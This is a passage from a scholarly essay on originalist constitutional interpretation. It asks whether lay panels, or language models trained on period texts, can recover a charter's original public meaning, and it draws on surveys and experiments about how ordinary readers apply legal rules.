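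Originalists faced a version of this problem in 1980, when Paul Brest pointed out that the framers had different intentions and that there was no principled way to add them up. People now call this the summing problem. Solum thinks it rests on mistaken assumptions about how communication works. He distinguishes first-order communicative intentions from second-order ones, and he discusses ghostwriting. A politician who reads out a ghostwritten speech may not have thought about each sentence, but she can intend to communicate whatever the speech conveys to its audience. Members of a convention can do the same when they adopt a text. If each of them intends to communicate what the words will convey to the public, they need not share a detailed idea of what a clause means, and nobody has to add up their separate ideas.

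What the words convey depends on a common language and widely shared knowledge of the circumstances, both of which Solum thinks drafters and readers had. This is a good answer to Brest's problem, which was about authors, but Fallon's problem is also about readers. If the delegates intended to communicate whatever the public would understand, and members of the public understood different things, the delegates' intentions are consistent with one another but still don't select one meaning.

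Solum can reply that a term may have a correct meaning even when people disagree about it. Madison and Dickinson disagreed about "ex post facto", and the natural conclusion is that Madison was wrong about an established legal term. The reply works well there because the legal profession had a settled usage that Dickinson could look up. It works less well for "necessary", since Randolph and Hamilton both knew the word and no treatise could have settled their argument. So the best answer to Fallon comes from legal meaning, which tends to be more precise, but an originalist who relies on it gives up much of the reason for consulting laypeople.

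Scholars disagree about how often the original meaning is clear enough to decide a case. Fallon thinks it never resolves an issue that was historically contested or that reasonable people can dispute today. Solum claims it has "bite" in a substantial number of cases, including important ones. He says his larger project needs a defence of that claim, among other things, and adds in a footnote that the work is not yet halfway from an idea to a first draft.

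#### Readers outside the electorate

The adopting public also included many people who had no vote. Fox (2016), in *Counterpublic Originalism and the Exclusionary Critique*, examines the objection that originalism takes its meanings from a time when the law shut women, minorities and many poorer white men out of politics. Part of that objection concerns why people should obey a text that their ancestors had no chance to reject. McGinnis and Rappaport have argued elsewhere that later amendments repaired this defect by bringing the excluded groups in. Even if that argument succeeds, it explains only why the text binds people now, not what it meant to those who were excluded.

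Fox argues that originalists wrongly assume a single public with one understanding of the Constitution's meaning, and that this public is usually the dominant group. He finds several publics in the period after the Civil War. African Americans and feminists formed what he calls counterpublics, communities that held their own debates and challenged the dominant view of ideas such as citizenship and equal protection. The amendments of those years dealt with these ideas, and the people who had been denied citizenship had thought hard about what it involved.

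In *McDonald v. City of Chicago* (2010), the Supreme Court cited an 1865 convention of freedmen in South Carolina to support an individual right to bear arms. Fox says this was the first time the Court had cited a nineteenth-century Black convention. He welcomes the use of such sources but thinks other scholars and the Court took too little from them. To him, the sources suggest a right that was tied to equal citizenship and depended more on context when they are read with the rest of the debate among African Americans at the time.

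Solum's broad definition of the public includes these readers, so their pamphlets and speeches are evidence of public meaning like anybody else's. If they understood the words as the voters did, the case for a single public meaning is stronger. If they understood them differently, they add to the disagreement that Fallon describes, and an originalist needs a reason to prefer the voters' reading other than the fact that these readers were excluded from the vote.

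A panel drawn today from all adults would include the kinds of people the electorate of 1788 left out. That may be an excellent reason for the public to trust the panel, but it doesn't make the panel more representative of any historical public. The panel would also have to report more than a total. If 70 in 100 endorse a ruling on equal citizenship, and most of the other 30 belong to one community that reads the clause differently, the total hides that community's reading, which Fox thinks an interpreter should know about.

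### A reader made by lawyers

Fallon notes that some originalists define public meaning as what informed members of the public actually understood, while others define it as what a reasonable person who knew the public facts would have understood. He thinks the difference is usually small in practice, since historians can rarely discover what most individuals thought. For a lay panel the difference is large, because the second definition does not equate the meaning with any actual person's understanding. Fallon quotes Gary Lawson and Guy Seidman, who use the second definition and openly seek the understanding of a reasonable person "artificially constructed by lawyers".

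Grove (2022), in *Testing Textualism's "Ordinary Meaning"*, develops the point for statutes. She responds to scholars who survey the public to check whether judges have found a law's ordinary meaning. James Macleod, for instance, gave people short accounts of an employer who fires a gay or transgender worker and asked whether the employer had acted because of the worker's sex. The answers favoured the interpretation that the Supreme Court majority had adopted. Grove doubts that such a survey could have shown the majority to be right or wrong. She argues that many textualists treat "ordinary meaning" as a legal concept and find it by asking how a hypothetical reasonable reader would take the words.

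In *Maillard v. Lawrence* (1853), the Supreme Court had to decide whether a shawl was "wearing apparel". The Tariff Act of 1846 taxed wearing apparel at 30 per cent and silk goods not covered elsewhere at 25 per cent, so an importer's bill could depend on the answer. Some evidence suggested that merchants did not use the phrase to include shawls. The Court preferred the ordinary sense and held that a shawl was a familiar, everyday item of clothing. "Ordinary" here meant that the merchants' specialised usage did not count, and the Court did not need to know what percentage of Americans would have agreed.

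Textualists disagree about how well informed the reasonable reader is and how much context she takes into account. Grove regards these as legal and normative questions whose answers judges should defend openly. Her argument creates a problem for originalists such as Solum, who holds that an interpretation is true or false. If lawyers choose the reader's knowledge for normative reasons, part of what the text "meant" depends on their choice. Two honest courts that imagined different readers could then reach different rulings even if they agreed on every historical fact.

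Tobia, Slocum and Nourse had taken the opposite position in *Statutory Interpretation from the Outside* (2022). They argue that if ordinary meaning matters to interpretation, interpreters should look at how ordinary people actually understand legal rules. The disagreement is partly about why the ordinary reader matters. A judge may appeal to this reader because citizens are entitled to read the law for themselves and know what it requires. That reason concerns real citizens, so if they turn out to understand the law differently, the judge can't answer by calling the reader hypothetical. Such a finding is a much weaker objection to a judge who uses the reasonable reader only to make judges more consistent with one another.

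Like the hypothetical reader, the reasonable person in negligence law is a legal construct. A driver cannot escape liability with a poll showing that most people drive as badly as he does. Yet courts routinely ask jurors to decide what a reasonable person would have done, so laypeople can have a role in applying a hypothetical standard. But the law gives jurors authority to settle the question, while the verdict of the panel that reviews the machine is only evidence. Somebody therefore has to explain why that verdict is good evidence about a hypothetical reader.

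The first step would be to specify what the reader knows. If she knows the English of 1788 and the news of the day, then newspapers, letters and dictionaries are evidence about her, because they show what a person in her position could have known. If she also knows law, Blackstone is evidence as well. Choosing between these readers requires an argument about why the constitution binds, which no dictionary or poll can supply. A survey can then provide evidence about the chosen reader, but only if its respondents know what she is supposed to know.

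Gary Lawson and Patricia Granger, whom McGinnis and Rappaport quote, argue that the original meaning of a "proper" law can protect rights that the public of 1789 did not recognise but would have recognised after hearing all the relevant arguments and information. In the same way, electronic surveillance can be a "search" if the eighteenth-century public would have called it one had it understood the technology. A panel that hears both sides before it votes roughly imitates this public, but the imitation is hard to check because nobody can brief the people of 1789 and compare their answers with the panel's.

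The imaginary reader and real ones seem to agree in most cases. Martinez compared the two in disputes where rival rules of interpretation supported different readings, and found that in about four cases out of five, courts had chosen the reading most participants converged on. A single poll that contradicts an interpreter might therefore be one of the exceptions. If polls kept contradicting the same interpreter, whether a judge or a machine, it would be reasonable to ask whether that interpreter's imaginary reader resembled real ones.

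### What each account makes of lay testimony

The figures in the table are upper limits. They are based on the assumptions that the language has not changed since adoption and that panellists report how they read the text rather than what they would like it to require. In practice, a country could not rely on either assumption.

| Whose understanding counts | Worth of a lay verdict without legal advice | What would add to it |
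|---|---|---|
| Ordinary readers, by their own lights | Direct evidence of meaning, and better evidence the more panellists reach it separately | More independent readers |
| Ordinary readers who rely on lawyers for technical terms (Solum) | Direct evidence for plain words; for technical terms, a sign that somebody should consult a lawyer | Advice on the technical terms, though the advice then supplies the evidence |
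| Readers who know the language of the law (McGinnis and Rappaport) | Some evidence about the broad outline; misleading where a familiar word had a legal sense | Training that would make the panellists less lay |
| Several groups who disagreed (Fallon, Fox) | Evidence about the undisputed minimum; beyond it, only a record of who reads the text how | Separate results for each group, which still could not make one reading the correct one |
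| A hypothetical reasonable reader (Grove) | Weak evidence, unless the panellists know what that reader is supposed to know | A defended description of the reader, and a briefing to match |

A country that hasn't decided among these accounts can still use a lay verdict where the accounts agree, as they do on the word "dollars" in the Seventh Amendment. A farmer who handled Spanish silver in 1791 knew what a dollar was about as well as any judge did, and there is no sign that voters and non-voters used the word differently. A panel of first readers would therefore have been excellent witnesses to what "twenty dollars" meant. Present readers know the word just as well, but they learned it from a different currency. Even the farmer, though, would have had to ask someone about the phrase "Suits at common law" in the same amendment.

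## Whether present readers understand an old text as its first readers did

Under Article IV of the United States Constitution, the federal government must protect each state against invasion and, if the state asks for help, against "domestic Violence". People now use that phrase for violence within a family. A modern reader will probably still work out that it means riots and rebellions inside a state, because it comes soon after "Invasion" and a state legislature would hardly ask for federal troops to deal with violence in the home. The Seventh Amendment gives her no similar clue to the meaning of "twenty dollars", because a sum in modern money also makes sense there.

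Premise 3 of the argument for lay panels is that present readers can recover a charter's original meaning. Changes in what words mean threaten this premise, but the size of a change is a poor guide to how badly it misleads readers. The modern sense of "domestic violence" is so far from the old one that it doesn't fit the sentence, so readers notice the change. The most harmful changes are those where the modern sense still fits, because readers may not notice them.

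People easily miss a change in a word's meaning because of how they learn words. Children learn "dollar" from adults who handle the money of the day, and hardly ever from a definition. Americans argued fiercely over paper dollars in the nineteenth century, when they were new and everybody could compare them with coin. Someone born long afterwards has met only the later use of the word and has no earlier use to compare it with.

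A panel's vote will not expose the mistake either. Panellists will often disagree about an obscure clause, which is a warning, but twelve people who all learned the same modern sense will agree. Legal training offers little protection, since even the *Harvard Law Review* note on the twenty-dollar clause took the word in its modern sense.

Solum thinks that modern readers' intuitions usually match the original meaning. The rule that a member of the House of Representatives must be at least twenty-five is as clear now as it was in 1787. He adds that people have never stopped reading the Constitution, so its original meanings may still influence how Americans use some of its words. But panels would review contested rulings, not questions as clear as the age rule, and those rulings probably involve more than their share of words whose meanings have shifted. The panels could therefore be wrong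 in many of their cases even if Solum is right about most of the text.

### Evidence from the period

Solum recommends checking intuition against several kinds of evidence. Old dictionaries are the most familiar, but they have limits. Samuel Johnson's dictionary described British usage and was published in 1755, more than thirty years before the Philadelphia Convention. Noah Webster's American dictionary did not appear until 1828. Each man worked largely alone, from his own knowledge and a small sample of texts.

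A corpus is a large, searchable collection of texts, and it lets researchers look at usage directly. Its great advantage here is that a search can turn up a sense that nobody thought to look for. Someone who searched the newspapers of the 1780s for "dollar" would presumably soon come across Spanish coins. (Spelling complicates the work, because writers of the period could also put "cruell and unusuall".)

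Solum's other remedies require more reading. Immersion means reading diaries, novels, newspapers, pamphlets and records of speech until the language of the period becomes familiar, though he says whether anyone can become truly competent this way is an open empirical question. The constitutional record supplies context, which is whatever an ordinary member of the public could have known at ratification, such as the course of the War of Independence. Madison's secret notes are not part of that context, but they may be evidence of it. Solum considers the evidence for a meaning strong if intuition, dictionaries, corpora and immersion all support it.

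A country could give its panellists some of this material, such as fifty sentences from the 1780s that contain the word "dollar". They would probably reach the right answer, but they would infer it from the exhibits, as a jury does, whereas the farmer of 1791 knew it from using the coins. The quality of the panel's answer would therefore depend on how well the sentences were selected. Somebody would have to suspect that "dollar" needed checking and then choose fifty examples from what may be thousands. If the machine interpreter did both, its own reading could influence the panel through the exhibits, and premise 5 would fail.

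Background facts are less of a problem. A panel told about the War of Independence learns what nearly every first reader knew, and still has to interpret the clause for itself. Immersion would change the panellists much more. After six months of reading eighteenth-century newspapers, they might read more like the farmer than almost anyone alive, but they would have become amateur historians. That might seriously bother a government that hoped the panel would speak for the public. An originalist has no reason to object, because she wanted ordinary people only as a way to learn how the first readers understood the text.

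An examiner could test whether the immersion has worked by removing words from period passages that the panellists have never seen and asking them to fill the gaps. If they do no better than people who have done none of the reading, there is no reason to trust their sense of the old language.

### Asking people now about 1964

The fullest attempt to recover a past public meaning by asking living people concerns a statute. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against anyone "because of" their "sex". In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that this protects gay and transgender employees. The justices who wrote the three opinions all claimed to follow the statute's original public meaning. While the cases were pending, Macleod surveyed ordinary readers on the question before the Court for *Because of Sex*. Grove doubts the value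 of these surveys.

Both sides in the litigation had accepted a narrow definition of "sex" dating from the statute's enactment, but they disagreed about the causal words. Macleod therefore ran survey experiments in which nationally representative samples of people applied the statute's language to particular dismissals. Most respondents said that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender also fires that person "because of" sex, even on the narrow definition. The result was still clearer when the question used the statute's other causal phrase, "motivating factor". Courts had long treated discrimination over gender stereotypes as unlawful. Respondents thought the statute covered discrimination over sexual orientation at least as clearly, and transgender discrimination more clearly.

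These answers come from living people, so they are evidence about 1964 only if the respondents understood the words as people did then. The supplied definition replaces the respondents' own sense of "sex" with an older one. "Because of" has to mean now what it meant then, which is plausible for such a common phrase. But Congress added "motivating factor" in 1991, so answers about it bear on what the public understood in that year.

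Present readers are least reliable as a guide to how first readers would have applied a text, because people can share every definition and still disagree about a case. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *Bostock*, argued that ordinary Americans in 1964 would have been shocked to learn that the law covered transgender employees, at a time when people widely regarded homosexuality as immoral, criminal or a mental disorder. Someone in 1964 might have said that an employer who fired a man for dating men did so because of his conduct, and never have considered that a woman who dated men would have kept her job. Even respondents old enough to remember 1964 may judge the case differently now because of what they have lived through since.

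Macleod thinks judges keep disagreeing about what an ordinary reader would say because they imagine her answering different questions and drawing on different outside information, usually without saying so. A reader in 1964 might have agreed that a man fired for dating men would have kept his job had he been a woman, but still have answered "no" if asked whether the Civil Rights Act protected homosexuals. A panel will face the same ambiguity whenever its instructions don't specify which question to answer.

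In *The Meaning of Sex*, Eskridge, Slocum and Gries (2021) reject the narrow definition itself. They conclude from a corpus analysis that "gender" and "sexual orientation" were hardly words at all in 1964, and that people used "sex", alone or in compounds, for ideas that now have their own names. If they are right, the meaning of "sex" has narrowed since then. All the justices in *Bostock*, despite their other disagreements, assumed that it had not changed, which would be the same mistake as the one about "dollars".

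The finding helps Macleod's conclusion, because his respondents found the employees covered even though the definition he gave them may have been too narrow. But it also shows the limits of his method. A researcher can correct for changes in meaning by supplying a definition only if he already knows the original meaning, which is what the survey is supposed to discover. The corpus evidence is also open to doubt, because speakers who could use "sex" broadly may still have read it narrowly in a list that also contains race, colour, religion and national origin.

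Eskridge and colleagues distinguish changes in what words mean from changes in the things people apply them to. They imagine a 1964 rule that bans vehicles from a park. Segways did not exist then, and motorised wheelchairs have since become bigger and faster, so the rule may cover new cases even if the meaning of "vehicle" has not changed. They call this societal dynamism and argue that originalists have no reason to resist it. Another example they give is gay and transgender people, who they say did not exist as social groups in 1964, or existed in a very different form, partly because the law then treated same-sex intimacy as a crime. They see two other kinds of change as problems for originalists: linguistic dynamism, their term for drift in word meaning, and normative dynamism, in which changing values influence how people interpret the rule.

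A panel can cope with societal change. Someone who has seen a Segway is better placed than anyone in 1964 to judge whether it is a vehicle in the 1964 sense. But today's panellist may also answer "yes" because they are using a newer sense of "vehicle", or because they believe parks ought to be quiet. The vote is the same in each case, so a difference between past and present answers does not by itself prove that the panel has misread the text.

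### If the word never changed

Collins (2011), in *Why the Debate Between Originalists and Evolutionists Rests on a Semantic Mistake*, argues that a word's meaning need not change when speakers begin to use it differently. He starts from semantic externalism, the theory that a word's reference depends partly on the world and not only on what speakers believe. People a hundred years ago had different theories about gold, but they were in contact with the same element, so their word referred to the same stuff as ours, and some of what they believed about it was false.

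Collins takes a legal example from the philosopher Michael Moore. A statute allows doctors to remove organs from a consenting donor who is dead. When the legislature passes it, everyone considers a person dead once the heart and lungs have failed and consciousness is lost. Later, doctors learn that they can revive some people in that condition, such as victims of near-drowning. If usage at enactment settled the meaning, a court would have to let doctors take organs from people they could have saved, or else give "dead" a new meaning and so apply a law that the legislature had not passed. On the externalist view, "death" always referred to the real event, whatever its nature turned out to be, and the first readers had mistakenly applied the word to some people who were still alive.

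If the theory is right, neither first nor present readers are authoritative about a word like "death". A poll of every citizen at enactment would show what people believed about death, but a court that needs to know whether someone is dead should ask a doctor. Collins wants to extend the theory to moral words. Few of the framers would have called flogging cruel, but most people now would. He thinks the two groups disagree about the same thing, so at least one of them is wrong. This requires a fact about cruelty that doesn't depend on what either group thinks, and many philosophers deny that there is one.

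Externalism helps much less with "dollars". Gold has a nature that chemists could discover, but a coin was a dollar because people and governments treated it as one. Collins accepts that some words, such as "gay", change their literal meaning, and admits that these cases are hard to tell from the rest. He proposes that when suitably informed people take an old sentence at face value, interpreters should presume that its words have kept their meaning. Modern readers take "twenty dollars" at face value until somebody tells them about the silver. The presumption is therefore reliable only after someone has found the drift, so it doesn't solve a panel's difficulty with drift that nobody has found.

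Collins goes further with a thought experiment by the philosopher Mark Wilson. Some islanders who have never seen an aircraft watch a B-52 bomber land and call it a bird. They feel they are using the word as they always have. If they had first found the same plane wrecked in the jungle, they would have called it a house and felt equally sure that the meaning of "bird" had not changed. Nothing in their earlier usage settles whether the word covered aircraft. Collins concludes that later usage can settle the question, even for what people said before the plane arrived. He calls this view temporal externalism and concedes that it is counterintuitive.

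On this view premise 3 would be much safer, because present readers could not easily drift from a meaning that their own usage helps to determine. But a reader in 1791 could not have known everything she was agreeing to, since some of it depended on events that had not yet happened. We would also have to reject Solum's claim that adoption fixed the meaning. A machine interpreter makes the theory even harder to accept, because over several generations its rulings would influence how people used the charter's words. If it misread a clause and the public adopted its usage, the misreading might count as correct from the beginning, and no panel could show otherwise.

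### Models trained on old texts

If living people cannot read as the first readers did, a language model might be a better stand-in. A language model learns to predict text from a large collection of writing. Several groups have built models only from writing that predates a chosen year, and some behavioural scientists hope to use them to simulate study participants who are no longer alive.

Adapting a current model would cost less than training a new one on period writing, but Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that this was not enough. When they gave a modern model further training on period prose, its output fooled an automated judge, though human readers could still tell it from authentic text when they saw the two side by side. The researchers tentatively concluded that a reliable simulation may need a model trained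 on period writing from the start.

Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TimeCapsule*, built a model from Victorian texts. Two humanities scholars who examined its output alongside real Victorian excerpts mistook about 40 per cent of the real ones for machine output. The sample is very small, but the result is a reason not to rely on expert judgment to certify that a model sounds right.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter check in *A Language Model from 1913*. They built a model called TypewriterLM and tested it and several others on historical events from 1700 to 2025. A good stand-in for past readers should be able to describe events before its cutoff date but none after it. The table gives the percentage of events each model described correctly. The lower figure in each range counts only descriptions that also gave the right year.

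| Model | Training text | Parameters (adjustable values) | Earlier events described | Later events described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule | 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | 0–0.5% | 0% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | 6.2–20.3% | 0.1–0.6% |
| Talkie | Before 1931 | 13 billion | 34.5–53.3% | 0–0.9% |

The models contain very little information about events after their cutoff dates, though most also contain little about earlier events. Some later information still leaks in. TypewriterLM gave a correct answer about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the statute that contains Title VII. Luo and colleagues traced the error to a library catalogue that dates a journal by its first volume, so volumes from after 1913 entered the training data. They warn that later social values could also leak in, and these are much harder to detect than a stray fact. They would also do more damage when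 interpreting a charter, because a model with modern values could give a modern reading in convincing old prose.

A model trained only on texts from before a cutoff date is not equivalent to a reader from that date. TypewriterLM was trained on two centuries of books, mostly from the nineteenth century. When Luo and colleagues asked it about words whose senses changed with industrialisation, it gave both the older senses and the newer ones, which a reader in 1791 could not have known. The dates of the available texts are another obstacle, because copyright-free digitised English books are most plentiful for the century before 1931, and neither 1791 nor 1964 falls within that period. Luo and colleagues mention models trained on newspapers with cutoffs as late as 1963, but these have only 110 million parameters.

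*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can represent particular people and settings, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s. Its 866 questions draw on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930, and nearly all the correct answers come from the texts themselves. One version of the test measured whether a model assigned a higher probability to the authentic answer than to several wrong ones. An interpreter has a similar task, which is to judge which of two readings would have seemed natural at the time. Talkie, the best model, succeeded on only 39.5 per cent of the fill-in questions and 24.9 per cent of those that required a passage to suit a social setting. Underwood and colleagues judged that no model had scored well enough to support historical research of this kind.

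In the other version, the models wrote their own answers. On a scale where authentic answers average 90, the best current commercial models scored about 72 for passages in a given setting and Talkie scored about 33. Even the best models tended towards caricature, with misplaced thees and thous and women who were too pious. Talkie's prose read, on average, as about thirteen years later than the date the question specified. Underwood and colleagues have not measured how well people do on the test, so these results don't show whether an immersed panel would beat the models.

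Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) offer somewhat more direct evidence about past opinion in *Time Machine Experiments*. They asked Talkie to judge twelve contested practices, such as a married woman taking a job when her husband could support her. For eight of these, they could compare its judgment with an old Gallup poll, and it matched the majority view on five. Random guessing would do at least that well about 36 per cent of the time. Gallup began polling only after 1930, so even perfect agreement would not have shown that Talkie matched opinion in its own period. Yakura and colleagues say that talking to such a model does not establish what people in the past believed.

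Talking to Talkie, a period model, changed what people believed about the past. In one study, 240 participants talked to either Talkie or a modern model and predicted its moral judgments, in sessions that typically lasted 22 minutes. Those who talked to Talkie lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, while those who talked to the modern model lowered theirs only from 5.54 to 5.39. A panel that consulted a period model before voting might be just as impressionable, and it would have no way of knowing whether its new picture of the first readers was accurate.

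All these models also learn from texts that people published and libraries kept. Underwood and colleagues deliberately sought writing by women, a formerly enslaved man and authors published in Bombay and Tokyo, but they still describe their sources as weighted towards elites. Solum's public is much wider. It includes people such as farmers who argued about the Constitution in taverns, and they probably left no writing for a model to learn from.

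### A charter read for centuries

The Seventh Amendment is less than 250 years old, and a machine could interpret a charter for far longer than that. Changes in meaning accumulate, so a panel's verdict should become weaker evidence as a charter ages. Suppose, using invented figures, that panellists who understand the words endorse 80 of every 100 faithful rulings and 20 of every 100 unfaithful ones, for a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose also that each century brings a 5 per cent chance that the decisive word in a case changes unnoticed and reverses their answers. If nobody knows which words have changed, the ratio falls to about 2.9 after two centuries, 2.0 after five and 1.3 after ten. It reaches 1 after about thirteen and a half centuries, and from then on an endorsement is evidence against the ruling.

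Real words do not change at a steady rate, and their drift eventually becomes noticeable. Readers today can tell that they need help with a thirteenth-century letter because its language is obviously foreign. They may be most likely to misread a charter during the long period when it still looks like ordinary prose. After that, they will know they need a translation and will depend on the translator.

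A country that adopts a charter now can prepare for later readers understanding it differently, because it can still question the first ones. It could ask several thousand of them how the text applies to a few hundred test cases and store their answers with a dated corpus of the language. Every later panel could then judge a sample of those cases before it reviewed any rulings. If panels began to depart from the stored answers on cases about one clause, officials would know which words to investigate. The check would cover only situations that people had imagined at the founding, and a mismatch might reflect a change in the world or in people's values rather than in the meaning of the words. But later generations would have a record of how ordinary first readers applied the text, which nobody collected in 1791.

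## How lay readers apply a legal text to a case

How the first readers of a charter applied it does not quite show what it meant to them, though some originalists treat the two as the same. Justice Scalia championed the view that a practice people accepted as constitutional when they adopted the text must be constitutional now. In *The meaning of original meaning*, Greenberg and Litman reject this view and trace its appeal to an ambiguity in the word "meaning". In the strict sense, a word's meaning is roughly the knowledge of language that someone needs to use it, which dictionaries are meant to convey. In a looser sense, it also includes the things to which people apply the word. Greenberg and Litman think the Constitution's meaning in the strict sense cannot evolve, but the things a provision covers inevitably will. An originalist can therefore reject a founding-era practice that now looks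 unacceptable, but must also accept that any founding-era practice might turn out to be invalid.

A lay reader's verdict combines a judgment about meaning with a judgment about application. A panellist who reviews a ruling on flogging has to know what "cruel" means and then decide whether flogging is cruel. If she only calls the ruling unfaithful, we can't tell whether she disagrees with how the machine defined the word or with how it applied the word to flogging.

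Combining the two judgments also makes the verdict weaker evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 of every 100 panellists understand the decisive word correctly, that 80 in 100 apply their understanding correctly, and that either mistake reverses a yes-or-no answer. Then 72 get both steps right, and another two get both wrong and reach the right answer by accident. So 74 would endorse a faithful ruling and 26 would endorse an unfaithful one, a likelihood ratio of about 2.8, compared with 4 if everyone understood the word.

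For premise 4 of the argument for lay panels to hold, panellists must therefore be able to apply the wording of a legal text to a case, as well as be indifferent to who wins.

### Words in context

In 1931 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes held for the Supreme Court that a law against transporting stolen vehicles did not cover an aeroplane. The National Motor Vehicle Theft Act listed cars, trucks, wagons and motorcycles, followed by "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". Although an aeroplane seems to fit those last words, "vehicle" suggests something that travels on land when it follows a list of things that do.

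Lawyers call this principle *ejusdem generis*. It is one of many canons, the rules of thumb that judges use to read legal language, and one American casebook identifies at least 161. In *Statutory Interpretation from the Outside*, Tobia, Slocum and Nourse investigated which canons ordinary people follow without prompting. They gave 4,500 people in the United States and a sample of law students hypothetical scenarios that met the conditions for applying each canon. Some canons concern small words, such as whether "may" gives permission and "shall" imposes a duty. Others concern lists, such as whether the items after "include" are the only ones that count.

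Tobia and colleagues found that many of the canons reflect what they call an intuitive anti-literalism, meaning that people do not apply a rule's words as if they stood alone. They also found patterns that courts have not yet recognised as canons. For example, readers let the context limit words such as "all" and "every". To take an invented example, a hotel notice telling everyone to sign the register would apply to guests but not to the postman. Readers also follow the gender canon, under which a rule about "he" can cover a woman, and they can read the Constitution's "he" for the President the same way.

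These results suggest that untrained readers already do some of what judges learn to do, which is encouraging for lay panels. But canons can conflict. The law professor Karl Llewellyn argued in 1950 that in virtually any appeal where a judge relies on one canon, an equally applicable canon would have led to the opposite result. If he was right, readers who know all the canons intuitively might still split at random.

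Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, tested Llewellyn's argument with 180 real disputes in which a judge had claimed to follow the plain meaning by relying on one canon over another. He asked 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 non-lawyers to interpret the disputed words. In a given case, about three-quarters of participants tended to choose the same reading, much more agreement than the argument would predict. Lawyers with an incentive to be accurate predicted the majority's reading in about four cases out of five, roughly as often as the courts had adopted it.

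If exactly three-quarters of the public prefer one reading of a disputed text, a majority of twelve people who read it separately will choose that reading about 95 per cent of the time. A second panel would therefore usually agree with the first, but their agreement would not show that the popular reading is right. Martínez judges the courts by their match with the public consensus, so his results cannot show which is mistaken when they differ. He also found that leading AI models predicted the consensus about as well as the judges had, though no better. A machine interpreter could probably predict how a panel would read a sentence.

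Officials might try to check a panel's answers against a dictionary or a corpus. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia (2020) compared both with how people today understand words, then repeated the comparison with ten examples in a further experiment. Neither source reliably matched people's judgments, and the two differed greatly from each other. Dictionary definitions tend to be broad, whereas corpus data mostly point to typical cases. For example, a dictionary might define a vehicle as anything that carries people or goods, which would include a canoe, while a search of newspapers would mostly turn up cars and trucks.

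Advocates of corpus research often infer that a use of a word is not part of its ordinary meaning if that use never appears in a corpus. Tobia calls this inference the Nonappearance Fallacy, because people readily apply words in ways that the corpus does not contain. The problem matters for constitutions. In a 2018 dissent, for example, Justice Thomas cited corpus evidence that the phrase "expectation of privacy" does not appear in founding-era sources. The phrase's absence does not show which intrusions a reader in 1791 would have called a search.

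An official cannot conclude that a panel is wrong just because it disagrees with the dictionary. But a panel cannot resolve every such disagreement. Two panellists may agree that a canoe is an atypical vehicle and still disagree about whether a rule on vehicles covers it. Tobia regards the choice between a broad and a narrow criterion as a hard philosophical question, which we may be unable to settle by measuring meaning better.

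### No vehicles in the park

The best-known example in this area is the ban on vehicles in a park, which Eskridge and colleagues borrowed for their imaginary rule of 1964. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart introduced it in 1958 to show that a rule has a core of settled meaning. People may argue about bicycles and roller skates, but the rule plainly bans an ordinary car, and nobody needs moral reasoning to see this. Lon Fuller replied with the example of a working Second World War truck that some local patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is as much a vehicle as any car, but Fuller thought the rule obviously allowed it. He concluded that people cannot apply even the clearest rule without considering its purpose.

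Hart and Fuller were partly making predictions about how people use rules. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020) tested those predictions. In the first of its four studies, 272 participants considered a restaurant owner who banned dogs after one had run about and barked, and then judged a series of possible breaches. Of these participants, 96 per cent thought a badly behaved dog broke the rule, and 90 per cent said the same of a dog so quiet that people could mistake it for a toy. Only 7 per cent thought a goldfish broke the rule, and 48 per cent thought a guide dog did.

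A guide dog breaches the letter of the rule without defeating its purpose. A guest who obeys a ban on shoes but walks into the house with muddy bare feet does the opposite. In the second study, 200 participants judged both kinds of case under four rules, including the one about vehicles. The estimated probability that a participant would see a violation was 62 per cent when someone breached only the letter of a rule and 22 per cent when someone defeated only its purpose. Hart therefore seems closer to the truth, although a large minority disagreed with him in both kinds of case.

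The fourth study showed that this result depends on whether researchers also ask about blame. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that someone had broken a rule. Without a separate question about blame, they rated breaches of the letter (3.46) and breaches of the purpose (3.54) almost the same. When they could also say whether the person was morally blameworthy, the ratings were 4.58 for the letter and 3.45 for the purpose. Struchiner and colleagues suggest that once people could record blame separately, they took the question about the rule to concern something other than blame. If a panel can answer only "faithful" or "unfaithful", its members may use that one answer to express both whether they think the rule was broken and whether they think anyone is to blame.

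Only 101 of the 200 participants in the second study, and 125 of the 364 in the fourth, reported having no legal training. Struchiner and colleagues found the same patterns after accounting for training, but a researcher studying lay panels would have recruited more laypeople.

Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues (2022) have since filled some of this gap with a larger project, *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, which recruited 5,794 participants across several studies, including a survey in 15 countries. They also found that the letter of a rule influenced people more than its spirit, and that legal experts were more likely than laypeople to set their moral evaluations aside. They then tested whether people follow the letter because it helps them coordinate, since people who disagree about what is right can still expect one another to have read the same words. In a two-player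 game, giving participants an incentive to match the answer of a partner they could not communicate with made them rely more on the rule's literal meaning.

These findings are compatible with the anti-literalism found in the research on canons, because the two concern different steps. The canons help a reader work out what a rule conveys, for example that a rule listing land vehicles does not cover aeroplanes. The experiments on letter and spirit mostly used rules whose words were already clear, and tested whether a rule's purpose could override them.

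### Whether moral appraisal is a mistake

When people depart from the letter of a rule, they may be following the rule-maker's purpose or their own moral views. Earlier experiments could not distinguish these explanations because their rules always had decent purposes. Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues therefore invented rules with evil purposes for *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (2023). In one story, a king sets a speed limit of 30 kilometres an hour. Some participants read that he wanted safer roads, and others that he wanted to amuse himself at his subjects' expense.

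In Ireland, 127 students on an introductory law course rated violations on a seven-point scale. When someone obeyed the words of a rule but defeated its good purpose, the average rating was 3.96. When the purpose was evil, the average was only 2.30, not much above the 1.83 for someone who had breached neither the words nor the evil purpose. The students had read what the rule-maker wanted in every case, but it affected their ratings only when they approved of it.

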